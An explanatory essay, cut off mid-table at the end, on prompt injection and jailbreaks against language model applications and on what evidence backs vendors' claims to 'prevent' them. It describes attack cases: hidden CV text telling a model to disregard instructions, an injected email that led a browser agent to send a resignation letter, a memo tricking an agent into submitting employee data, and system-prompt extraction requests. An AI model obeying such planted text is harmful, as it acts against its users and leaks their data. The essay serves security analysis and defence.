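# Security Guarantees in Practical Guidance on Language Model Safety, and the Evidence Behind Them

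## Attacks on language model applications and the guidance written about them

A language model application is a program that sends text to a large language model, a system trained to continue text, and then displays the reply or acts on it. Chatbots are the most familiar kind, but others rank job candidates, summarise web pages, write code or manage email. Since 2022 people have found two ways to attack these applications. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce something that its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. In a prompt injection, text from an untrusted source makes the application act against the intent of its user or developer. No complete remedy exists for either. Companies still build these applications, and much of the large body of practical guidance written for them claims that a particular measure will "prevent", "block" or "stop" attacks.

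### How an application builds a prompt

The prompt is the text that goes to the model, and the user types only part of it. The developer writes the system prompt, a standing set of instructions in ordinary language about what the application is for, what tone to take and what to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a financial assistant instructed to answer graciously and concisely. The program then adds the user's message and often material that neither the developer nor the user wrote, such as a web page, a CV or the output of another program.

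Software frameworks build prompts from templates, in which the developer's text has gaps for values that are filled in while the program runs. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison described a working translation service that consisted only of a sentence asking for a translation, followed by whatever the user typed. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that only the text itself separates instructions from data in such a prompt, and the model has to infer which parts carry authority.

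Before the model processes the prompt, a component called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with an integer. At this stage, makers of chat models mark the parts of the prompt with special tokens, which open and close each message and name its role: system, user, assistant or tool. According to *Inside the Prompt*, an explainer from the AI security company HiddenLayer, these tokens typically have numbers outside the range of the ordinary vocabulary. The roles are also ranked. The system prompt takes priority over the user's messages, and the model should treat a tool's output as information rather than instructions. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the prompt. Model makers train the model to follow them, and no other part of the program enforces the ranking.

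*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) writes the input as *x* = (*s* ‖ *u*), where *s* is the developer's trusted text, *u* is the untrusted text and ‖ means "followed by". The same function *E* turns every token in *s* and *u* into a vector. The model *f* maps the resulting sequence of vectors to a probability distribution over actions, such as producing a certain next token or calling a tool. Each position in *x* has a label, trusted or untrusted, but *f* does not take the labels as input, so it can recover them only from the text, including role markers.

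Willison (2025) holds that models cannot consider the source of a token at all once processing starts. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) supports a slightly weaker claim, because its experiments show that role markers do leave a trace in a model's internal states. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained small classifiers to read the role from those states, so the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. When applied to injected text, however, the classifiers identified the role that the text imitated instead of the role its marker gave. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. The second result is a correlation, but both results suggest that text that sounds like the user tends to get the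 user's authority.

A developer can add "treat the following as data" to a prompt, but an attacker can also add text to that prompt. The survey *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

### Who attacks and who is harmed

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Suppose a school offers a homework helper with instructions never to give finished answers, and a pupil gets one anyway by asking it to play a teacher reading out the answer key. NIST lists this sort of role-play among the common jailbreak methods. If the request were more dangerous, the user could use the answer to harm other people.

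Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, and it targets the task the developer set. In Riley Goodside's example, which Willison took up in 2022, a translation prompt returned a joke because the text to be translated included an instruction to write one. Days later a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and users soon embarrassed the startup by getting the bot to recite its instructions and threaten the president. Willison's post spread the term "prompt injection", though Willison has since said that the term first appeared in a tweet four months earlier.

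The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" overlap, and writers use them loosely. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that people often say one when they mean the other. Pillar Security, a security vendor, reports in its blog post *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that the non-profit OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The infrastructure company Cloudflare instead treats injection as one method of jailbreaking. This inconsistency affects purchases. Pillar notes that product pages offer "prompt injection protection" without specifying which of these attacks the product addresses.

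In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who never interacts with the application leaves text where it will later read it, on a web page or in an email, and the attack is triggered when someone else uses the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described this attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. They found that text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer the Bing Chat sidebar when the user had the page open.

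A CV with hidden text is an everyday example of such an attack. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes how a British recruiter, Louis Taylor, found a line in white text at the foot of an engineer's CV that told ChatGPT to disregard its instructions and report an exceptional candidate. Taylor saw it only because he had turned all the text black. Hidden text like this can mislead an employer who relies on the ranking and hurt other applicants' chances. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which planted self-praise raised a CV's rank when candidates were about equally good and few of them cheated, but the advantage collapsed once many did.

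*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden injections in about 1% of 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting company hireEZ. More than nine in ten of these contained no instruction, only concealed material such as lists of skills for a machine to count. Such material still meets the definition of prompt injection if it moves the ranking against the employer's intent, but a filter that looks for commands would miss it. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that the number of CVs with hidden injections rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The share of CVs affected spiked in 2024 and slipped in the most recent year, while the volume of applications grew. The researchers declined on ethical grounds to test whether the hidden text changed any hiring outcome,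 and some applicants may have used a template without knowing what was in it. The 1% figure therefore does not show how many employers chose the wrong person because of hidden text.

When someone attacks an email assistant, the victim is usually the person who asked it for help. For example, a user asks for a summary of the morning's unread mail, and one message contains a paragraph addressed to the assistant. That paragraph could be a harmless prank, such as a request to end the summary with a limerick, but criminals have started using the method too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at both the human reader and the AI assistant.

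### What changes when the model has tools

An agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. It works in a loop. The model outputs the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then responds to the longer prompt. Each pass can add more outside text. Prompt injection can at worst make a CV screener return a wrong score, but it can make an agent do anything its tools allow.

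OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from the company's own testing of its browser agent. A second model, which OpenAI had trained to search for attacks, planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

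The damage from such an episode depends on what the agent can access. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares two agents that receive the same injection. One runs in a tight sandbox with few permissions and does little damage. The other can read the whole filesystem and stored passwords, and may send data out or change the system. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, planted text can keep affecting its behavior after the original email is gone.

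OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that attackers have turned to social engineering as models have become better at resisting blunt commands. Its example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, resembles a routine memo about a restructuring and mentions in passing that the assistant is authorized to submit employee details to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in testing with one particular user request.

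### Defences in outline

The measures that guidance recommends fall into six families.

- Instructions in the prompt mark off outside text and ask the model to treat it as material, not as orders.
- Training rewards the model for refusing forbidden requests and for ranking the developer's and user's instructions above anything in a document.
- Detectors, which vendors often call guardrails, are separate models or rules that label inputs, outputs or actions and block the unsafe ones.
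- Hidden checks plant something that the attacker cannot see, such as a secret word that the model must repeat, and treat its absence as a sign of injection.
- Human approval makes the application pause before a purchase, a sent email or another consequential step until the user confirms.
- Restrictions on tools limit, in ordinary code, what data the agent can read and what it can do, whatever the model outputs.

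Security writers call this last kind of restriction a deterministic safeguard. It can hold even after an attacker controls the model's output, so the Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone.

### Who writes the guidance, and for whom

Model makers write documentation and security posts for developers who build on their models and for people who use the finished products. In its post on its browser agent, OpenAI advises users to stay logged out where possible, read confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions. Users have to decide whether to give the agent access to a logged-in account, while developers have to decide which tools to connect. OpenAI is frank with both groups, and describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

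Product pages come from companies that sell defences, and their readers may be about to buy one. Cloudflare's *How to prevent prompt injection* explains the attack, lists five measures and ends with a pitch for the company's own service. The summary at the top credits validation and guardrails with "effectively preventing" attacks, but further down the measures "can help to prevent" them "or at least contain their damage". A buyer who reads only the summary will miss that weaker claim. Vendors can be more cautious. IBM also sells security products, yet it concedes in *What is a prompt injection attack?* that nobody has found a foolproof answer.

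OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes lists of software risks that its contributors compile. Prompt injection ranks first on its list for language model applications. Development and security teams use such lists as checklists when deciding whether an application is fit for release.

Government agencies write for readers who work less directly with code. Six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) for government, critical infrastructure and industry organisations deciding whether to deploy an agent and for what work. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. David C, a technical director at one of those agencies, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for security professionals.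 He tells them that some risk will remain after every defence is in place, and that a system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model. He also warns them about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

Courses and blogs reach beginners, who may only be deciding what to type into a template. Schulhoff's *Prompt Injection* is a free lesson for them, rated "easy", with a reading time of six minutes. These small decisions still end up in products, and one early course gave advice that failed. In 2023 the training company DeepLearning.AI, working with OpenAI, taught developers to put delimiters around the user's text so that the model would summarise any commands inside it instead of obeying them. The course's example was a stray request for a poem about pandas. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, tried the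 example, and it worked as the instructors had promised. He then wrote a different input, which did not tamper with the delimiters but made the summary look already finished, and the model produced the poem.

The instructors correctly reported that one attack had failed against one model, but their students learned this as a rule for keeping attackers out. A company choosing a detector, or an agency deciding whether an agent may read its mail, could lose more than a summary. When a writer tells them that a measure prevents an attack, what evidence supports that claim?

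## What a security guarantee says, and what weaker claims say

The more a claim covers, the more evidence it needs. A buyer who reads that a product "prevents prompt injection" will probably assume that it stops every attack, but the maker may know only that it stopped a few hundred particular attacks.

A guarantee in the strict sense has a definite form. It names a class of attackers *A* and a property *P*, for instance that an assistant never sends mail outside the company, and it claims:

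for every attacker *a* in *A*, the probability that *a* breaks *P* is at most *e*.

Sometimes *e* is zero. In cryptography it usually isn't, because anyone can try to guess a 128-bit key, but the chance that a guess succeeds is one in 2¹²⁸, which is negligible. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that formal definitions of security cover every attacker who satisfies some assumption about computing power. Nobody can test every such attacker, so a guarantee has to rest on a proof or on an argument from how the system works.

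Most tests of defences measure an average, whereas a guarantee bounds the worst case. A researcher runs a sample of attacks and reports the share that succeeded, which can be far below the worst case. If a detector misses one attack in a hundred, the average is 1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works can send it every time. Nasr and colleagues found a gap of about this size in two defences that mark or repeat parts of the prompt. The defences let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's ready-made attacks, but more than 90% once the researchers searched for attacks with the defence in place.

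### Four kinds of claim

Claims about defences fall mostly into four kinds, and they differ in what would prove them wrong.

| Kind | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | *P* holds against every attacker in *A*, except with probability *e* | One attacker in *A* who succeeds more often than *e* |
| Measured-rate claim | The defence stopped a given share of a given set of attacks | A repeat of the same test with a different result |
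| Comparative claim | The defence does better than a named alternative | A fair trial in which the alternative does as well |
| Best-effort claim | The defence makes attacks harder | Hardly anything |

The verbs "prevents", "blocks" and "stops" belong in guarantees. "The filter stops injections" reads as a guarantee but doesn't specify which attackers it covers, and most readers will assume it covers all of them. "Blocks" can also describe what a detector does to the inputs it flags. That use is accurate by definition, but it gives the buyer no information about the attacks the detector misses.

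A claim that a defence "reduces" attacks is a best-effort claim unless it includes a number. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes a way of training models to ignore instructions inside data. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks with planted instructions, the training cut the success rate of attacks on one model from 26.7% to 2.2%. This is a measured-rate claim about the benchmark's fixed attacks. *SecPO* (2026) makes the comparative claim that a newer training method resists adaptive attacks (attacks designed or optimised against the particular defence) better than *Meta-SecAlign* does, with no loss of usefulness on ordinary tasks.

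"Mitigates" is the most ambiguous of these verbs. In ordinary English it means "lessens", but security people also use it for a complete fix. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes that developers can "properly" mitigate one older kind of attack and may never "totally" mitigate prompt injection, so in his usage the adverb shows whether the fix is complete. If the writer gives an attacker class or a number, those are better clues to the kind of claim than the verb.

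A weaker claim, such as a rate measured in a hard test, can be more useful to a buyer than a guarantee against attackers the buyer will never face. Writers mislead readers when they have evidence for one kind of claim but word it as another.

### Why a database can offer a guarantee

The older attack that David C has in mind is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and its commands mix keywords with values. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, gives the example of a query for the street of a restaurant named 'Zur Post', where quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. If the restaurant is called Fred's Pizza, the apostrophe ends the name too early, and the database causes an error by treating the rest as part of the command. An attacker can exploit this by choosing text to follow the apostrophe that the database will run as a command.

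The dependable remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database engine parses only the command, so whatever Fred calls his restaurant, the name cannot run as a command. For years, many programmers instead tried to escape every dangerous character, but they missed some.

This fits the form of a guarantee exactly. *A* is everyone who can choose the value, *P* is that the value never changes the structure of the command, and *e* is zero. The argument rests on how the engine works, so nobody had to test restaurant names one by one. The guarantee holds only if the database software keeps the value and the command apart and the programmer uses parameters in every query, including later ones that reuse a stored name. *P* is also narrow, so parameters will not help if the programmer wrote a query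 that shows any customer's address to anyone who asks.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, set out three general requirements for separating commands from data. Something other than an input's content must determine whether the input is labelled as a command or as data. The system must be able to check that label before it runs anything. No input labelled as data may trigger an operation reserved for commands.

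Delimiters in a prompt meet none of these requirements, since they are part of the same token sequence as the text they mark off. Whether the model respects them depends on its training and partly on what that text contains. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* describes the task for researchers as making such labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative". David C grants that tags can make an attack harder, which is the right claim to make for them.

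### The NCSC's argument

David C published his post on 8 December 2025, after noticing that many security professionals with web experience thought prompt injection was essentially the same as SQL injection. He thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads people to expect the same kind of fix.

1. SQL injection and its relatives have real cures because the machine handles data and instructions differently, and the cure enforces the difference.
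2. A language model has no such difference inside it. It predicts the next token from the text so far, whoever wrote that text.
3. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete cure of the SQL kind. Detectors, training and marked-off data all try to lay the distinction over a technology that lacks it.
4. Some risk will therefore remain, and whoever owns the system has to manage it through design and operation, or do without a language model.

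His warning about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection follows from the third step, because their sellers are offering a cure that may not exist. He tells readers to look instead for sellers who understand how their product reduces the risk. He is especially wary of filters that search for known bad phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording an attack indefinitely.

He proposes replacing the SQL comparison with the "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so it makes sense to limit what it can do. He likes the rule that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools its owner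 would let a stranger use.

The strength of the argument varies between passages. In one paragraph a complete cure "may never" arrive, and in another the risk "can't be mitigated". The difference hardly matters to someone launching a product this month, because no complete cure is available either way. But it matters a good deal for what to expect over the next ten years, and for whether a claim to have solved the problem is worth considering.

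### From "no inherent line" to "never"

The second premise concerns what designers built into the model, but training can add distinctions that nobody built in. A language model has no built-in distinction between French and English either, yet it learns to tell them apart almost perfectly. The premise therefore leaves open whether training could teach a model to tell instructions from data just as reliably.

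Training has so far taught models to separate instructions from data fairly well, but the separation fails under stronger attacks. *Meta-SecAlign* reports impressive results against fixed attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) then tested attacks that revise themselves according to how the defended system responds. The defences that had done best on fixed attacks, including *Meta-SecAlign*, let through up to half of these. That figure comes from 40 cases chosen because the model was vulnerable to them, so it overstates the rate across all tasks, but the separation is still far from reliable. *SecPO* improved on this by training against stronger attacks, without reducing general ability (one small model averaged 47.5% over six benchmarks, against 47.3% with the older method). Attackers spend money to make data pass for instructions,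 but nobody spends money to make French pass for English, and that difference may be decisive.

Several research teams have tried to prove that training must fail. The most ambitious proof is in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, by Pant, Lohani and Kumar. One part of it concerns whether anything could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representations. The smallest achievable error is

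½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Any overlap means some error. But if TV were 0.9998, the best classifier would go wrong once in ten thousand cases, and the proof does not show that TV is lower than that. For the deeper layers it assumes the overlap, with supporting measurements from one small model. The researchers reply, reasonably, that an attacker can aim for the overlap. They also state that they expect attackers with larger budgets to do better and have not proved it.

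Another part of the proof starts from the endless ways of writing the same content. Training covers only finitely many of them, so good behavior on those cannot guarantee good behavior on the rest. This is correct, and it is a strong reason to distrust anyone who offers a guarantee based on training alone. But the researchers also conclude that the behavior will fail on an unseen wording, and that perfect prevention is therefore impossible. This doesn't follow from the lack of a guarantee. A child who has practised a finite number of sums may add correctly for the rest of her life, even though the practice didn't guarantee it.

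The theorem also concerns a property slightly different from resistance to prompt injection, namely that a model's refusals and tool permissions should depend on what untrusted text means and never on how it is encoded. A model could violate this property without being attacked, for example by summarising a document in plain text but refusing the same document in an unusual encoding. It could also satisfy the property while obeying every planted instruction, as long as it did so in every encoding. Even a flawless proof would therefore not show whether a model resists prompt injection in practice.

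Bhattarai and Vu make a weaker claim, that any separator learned from content alone is forgeable "with non-zero probability", and they state explicitly that separation may still succeed in practice. Taken literally, "non-zero" is a low threshold that encryption also meets, since a key can be guessed. Bhattarai and Vu don't estimate how small the probability can get, which a buyer needs to know. Their argument does rule out *e* = 0 for such a separator, so it also rules out any claim that training alone can match a parameterised query.

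*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof about a different target, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. Such a wrapper cannot at once be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every output safe. If safe prompts change gradually into unsafe ones, a continuous wrapper that leaves all the safe prompts unchanged must also leave unchanged some prompt exactly on the border. This limits products that promise to "sanitise" input without side effects. It does not apply to a detector that rejects some prompts, because rejection is not continuous, and the paper lists training and changes to the model's architecture among the things its theorems leave open. For finite sets of prompts, the paper shows that a complete defence must lose information, but that loss would matter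 little if, for example, the wrapper turned a thousand dangerous prompts into the same harmless one.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, is more careful with the word "never". It only conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model, and it lists provable separation as an open research problem, "if attainable". It also raises a difficulty missing from the SQL comparison, which is that people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in data. For example, someone who asks an agent to set up a printer from the manufacturer's web page wants it to follow the instructions there. Perfect separation of instructions from data would make that agent useless, unless something could also decide which instructions in the data it should follow. Nor would perfect separation catch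 an invoice that contains no instructions but gives the wrong account number.

"No inherent line" describes current designs, which designers can change. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) alters the first stage of the model, where each token becomes a vector. It rotates the vector of each token that arrives as data by a fixed amount, so the word "send" in an email is represented differently from "send" in the user's request. The surrounding program decides which tokens count as data, and nothing an attacker writes in the email can change that. Without any training against attacks, average attack success rates fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

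So the label in *ASIDE* is unforgeable, as Bhattarai and Vu require, but data can still trigger behavior that only commands should trigger, and did so in more than a quarter of the attacks on that second benchmark. Pant and colleagues cite *ASIDE* as an example of the separation their theorem calls for. Its results suggest that a model can receive a perfectly reliable label and still not act on it reliably. Systems that have come closer to the database's kind of guarantee, such as CaMeL, leave the decision to ordinary code instead of the model.

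Saying "never", then, goes further than anyone has proved. The evidence supports only the claim that no one has yet obtained a guarantee through training, and that a seller who claims to have one should give the buyer a kind of argument not yet found in the literature. This is enough to support David C's advice to plan for residual risk.

### What a clean record can show

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains that no observation can show that a system is secure, because security concerns the future. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but the absence of one is compatible with both a secure system and a flaw that nobody has found yet. So a seller who dismisses theory because nobody has broken the product in a year of use at a thousand companies hasn't shown that it is secure.

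Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, was concerned more with people who give advice than with sellers. To refute the claim "you must do *X* to be secure", someone would have to produce a system that is secure without *X*, and nobody can produce a system known to be secure. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by this logic his experience doesn't refute the claim that a stronger password is necessary. The checklist can therefore grow whenever someone discovers a new attack, while no possible observation can justify removing a measure from it. Guidance on prompt injection is new, and its lists of delimiters, filters and approval steps could easily grow in the same way.

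The weaker claim "*X* improves security" is still hard to refute. If people who do *X* suffer as many break-ins as people who don't, a defender of *X* can reply that it may be like a lifeboat, which helps only in a disaster, or that attackers may have found an easier way in. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, it would take millions of users and several years to see any effect. Herley considers it even worse to call *X* a "best practice", because that makes no claim at all.

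Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), an interview, he advises managers to describe the evidence that would convince them they were wrong. "Use delimiters" gives no such description. It would meet his standard if rewritten as "With this model, delimiters halve the success rate of attackers who have not seen the system prompt", which a competent tester could probably refute in an afternoon if it were false.

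Herley's argument might not trouble a careful engineer. Even if no one can test security against everything, forever, people can prove or refute security against a *stated* class of attackers, as the parameterised query shows. Herley mostly agrees. He exempts claims that a measure is *sufficient*, since one successful attack refutes them. His example is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a way for two strangers to agree on a secret over an open line, whose security proof assumes that a certain computation is hard. But he argues that the proof moves the uncertainty into the assumptions. An attacker who "steps outside" the model can still cause the bad outcome without invalidating the proof.

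The objection and the reply are both right. A proof can establish whether *P* holds for everyone in *A*, but not whether *A* includes the people who will actually attack, which is an empirical question. Cryptographers deal with this by defining *A* broadly. Since Kerckhoffs in the nineteenth century, they have assumed that the attacker knows the whole design except the key. Proofs about language models have had to define *A* rather narrowly.

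### A true guarantee that may not help

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, built what they describe as the first defence of this kind with a certificate, a proof that it resists every attack up to a certain size. Their target was a type of jailbreak in which the user appends a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request, and the model, which would have refused the request alone, complies. The defence, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe:

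1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to *d* tokens.
3. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, reject the prompt.

Suppose the attacker appended twelve tokens and *d* is 20. When the procedure has erased twelve tokens, what remains is the original request, without disguise. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the attack fails, whatever the twelve tokens were. In symbols, for a harmful prompt *P* and an added string *α*,

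E[erase-and-check(*P* + *α*)] ≥ E[is-harmful(*P*)] for every *α* of at most *d* tokens,

where both functions return 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", and E is the average over a set of harmful prompts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ possible endings of length 20, and 21 runs of the filter deal with all of them. The protection is real. When Kumar and colleagues attacked one of their filters without the erasing step, optimised endings of 20 tokens got every harmful prompt past it.

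This is a guarantee in the full sense, but it could still badly mislead a buyer. The headline result is that erase-and-check "certifiably detects" 92% of harmful prompts. That figure is the measured detection rate of the filter, a general-purpose language model, on 520 undisguised harmful prompts. The theorem guarantees that adding a short ending to those prompts cannot lower the rate. The other 8% get through without any attack, and the rate could be higher or lower on a different collection of harmful requests.

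The theorem covers only attackers who keep the harmful request word for word and add at most *d* tokens. It does not cover someone who rewords the request, translates it or turns it into a scene from a play, which ordinary users do without any technical skill. Kumar and colleagues name certificates that allow changes to the request as future work. The theorem also does not cover indirect prompt injection, where the user's request is harmless and the harm comes from the added text, so erasing that text leaves nothing for the filter to catch.

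Covering a wider class of attacks takes much more computation. Kumar and colleagues extended the proof to up to *d* tokens scattered anywhere in the prompt, but the number of versions to check then grows roughly as *n*^*d* for a prompt of *n* tokens. With their faster filter, checking a prompt took about a third of a second for two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for six. More checks also give the filter more chances to reject a harmless prompt. The basic version, with *d* at 20, already rejected about 3% of harmless prompts.

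Later certificates have the same character. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the model's responses, on the theory that these changes will break a finely tuned attack. Its proof assumes that an attack always fails once *k* characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success rates decay gradually as more characters change. It instead assumes that attacks fail with probability at least 1 − *ε*, and estimates the decay from two known attack methods. This assumption is more realistic, but the certificate is only as good as the measurements on those two methods. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that their defence cut the measured success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. They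 also give a proof that covers every variant within a certain "radius", which limits how many tokens the attacker may change. Marketing material could easily confuse the measured 1.2% with what the proof guarantees.

A company that wants to protect a public chatbot from odd strings of tokens might well buy one of these defences. If it is worried about customers who rephrase a question until they get an answer, the certificate covers almost none of their requests, and the filter's score on similar requests is the useful part of the offer.

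## The threat model, tested on vendors' documentation

A guarantee covers every attacker in a class *A*, and a threat model describes that class. It states who the attackers are, what they want, what they know, what they can access, what resources they have, and what counts as a successful attack. Weaker claims need a threat model too. If a detector stopped 95% of the attacks in a test, that result depends partly on how skilled the people who wrote the attacks were and how much time they had. A buyer can't use the figure without knowing how those people compare with the buyer's likely attackers.

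Microsoft, AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish documentation or posts about prompt injection, but some describe much more of a threat model than others.

### The parts of a threat model

Suppose a letting agency wants an assistant that reads tenants' emails, checks the rent ledger and drafts replies for staff. The agency could start by identifying what an attacker might want. One tenant might want a neighbour's bank details, while another might only want a reply that waives a late fee. Blocking outgoing bank details would not stop the assistant from drafting that waiver.

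Access is what the attacker can interact with and observe. A tenant can send email and read the reply, but can't open the ledger or type into the staff's chat window. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, has separate threat models for direct and indirect attacks. The agency trusts its staff, so it mostly needs protection from indirect attacks.

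The route of entry is the place where the attacker's text gets into the prompt. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists web pages, emails, shared documents and the data that tools return, plus images, audio and video for models that accept them. A plain text file is enough for an attack. The agency would have to count attachments as routes, along with any notes that plumbers and electricians can add to the ledger. Microsoft's documentation for its detector, Prompt Shields, has a table that pairs each type of attacker with a route and an aim.

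Knowledge covers which detector the agency uses, how the agency has set it, and what the system prompt contains.

Budget means money, time and the number of tries, and tries can be very cheap. Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, the product page for a service that screens prompts and responses, offers two million tokens a month free and further tokens at ten cents a million. A token is about four characters, according to *Model Armor overview*, the service's main documentation page. At 200 tokens a message, an attacker with an account could run 10,000 draft messages through the detector each month for free, and 5,000 more for every ten cents. A message that passes the detector still has to fool the model, and a customer may have chosen different settings from the attacker's. Even so, a security claim here should not assume that an attacker gets only a handful of tries.

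Some of the vendors' advice aims to limit how many times an attacker can try. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends having users register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or ID reduces risk further. Anthropic suggests slowing down or banning users who keep triggering refusals. These measures work on people with accounts, but they don't stop a stranger who sends emails, since the stranger can change addresses.

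The last part of the threat model is what counts as a successful attack. In Microsoft's 2025 post, an injection succeeds when the model follows the attacker's instructions, but Microsoft treats it as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user didn't intend. This is a sensible way to sort bug reports, but it isn't clear whether it covers a recruiter whose model ranks a candidate higher because of hidden text in a CV. That attack harms the recruiter even though no data left the company and no tool ran.

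Anthropic uses a different threshold in a plan for its safeguards. It is most concerned about "universal" jailbreaks, which extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. A system could do well by that standard even if users regularly got single forbidden answers out of it. The standard suits a developer worried about weapons, but a school with a homework helper needs to know about the single answers.

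### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captured its design. Only the key had to stay secret, and its users had to be able to change it whenever they liked. He reasoned that a key is easier to protect and replace than a design because it is short and fewer people know it.

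Very little in a defence against prompt injection resembles a key. The closest thing in Microsoft's post is one mode of spotlighting, a technique for marking untrusted text, in which the application puts a randomised delimiter before and after the text. It can draw a new delimiter for every request, so an attacker who knows the whole method still can't guess it. Microsoft's own example uses the fixed symbols << and >>, so a developer who copies it will have no secret. Even a secret delimiter only stops an attacker from forging the boundary, and the input that defeated the course example about panda poems worked without tampering with the delimiters.

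The rest is design, and attackers can learn most of it. Anyone can read the sample system prompts that Anthropic offers developers to copy. A developer's private system prompt may leak too. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the documentation for filters that AWS sells with its model-hosting service, has a separate category for such leaks. One of its examples is a user who asks the model to repeat everything above the message. AWS detects this category only in its "Standard" tier. An attacker can also study the detector by opening an account with the same vendor, as the prices of Model Armor show.

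Secrecy has some value. A criminal who sends the same paragraph to a million inboxes hasn't studied any one company's filter, and a company loses nothing by keeping its settings private. But a security claim that relies on the secret is a problem, because the company may not find out that it has leaked. Researchers who test a defence against attackers who know how it works also learn a good deal about how it would fare against attackers who don't. The results of Nasr and colleagues show that tests with uninformed attackers are a poor guide to how a defence would fare against informed ones.

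### What five vendors claim

The table gives the strongest wording about prompt injection or jailbreaks in each of seven documents. Two are posts, from July 2025 and March 2026. The other five are documentation that vendors revise in place, so their wording can change.

| Document | Strongest claim | Kind | Threat model stated | Evidence offered | Where the caveat stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
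| Microsoft, post on indirect injection | Deterministic defences "can guarantee that a particular attack will not succeed" | Guarantee, limited to particular attacks | Attacker, goals, routes, success | Research papers, no success rates | Next to the claim |
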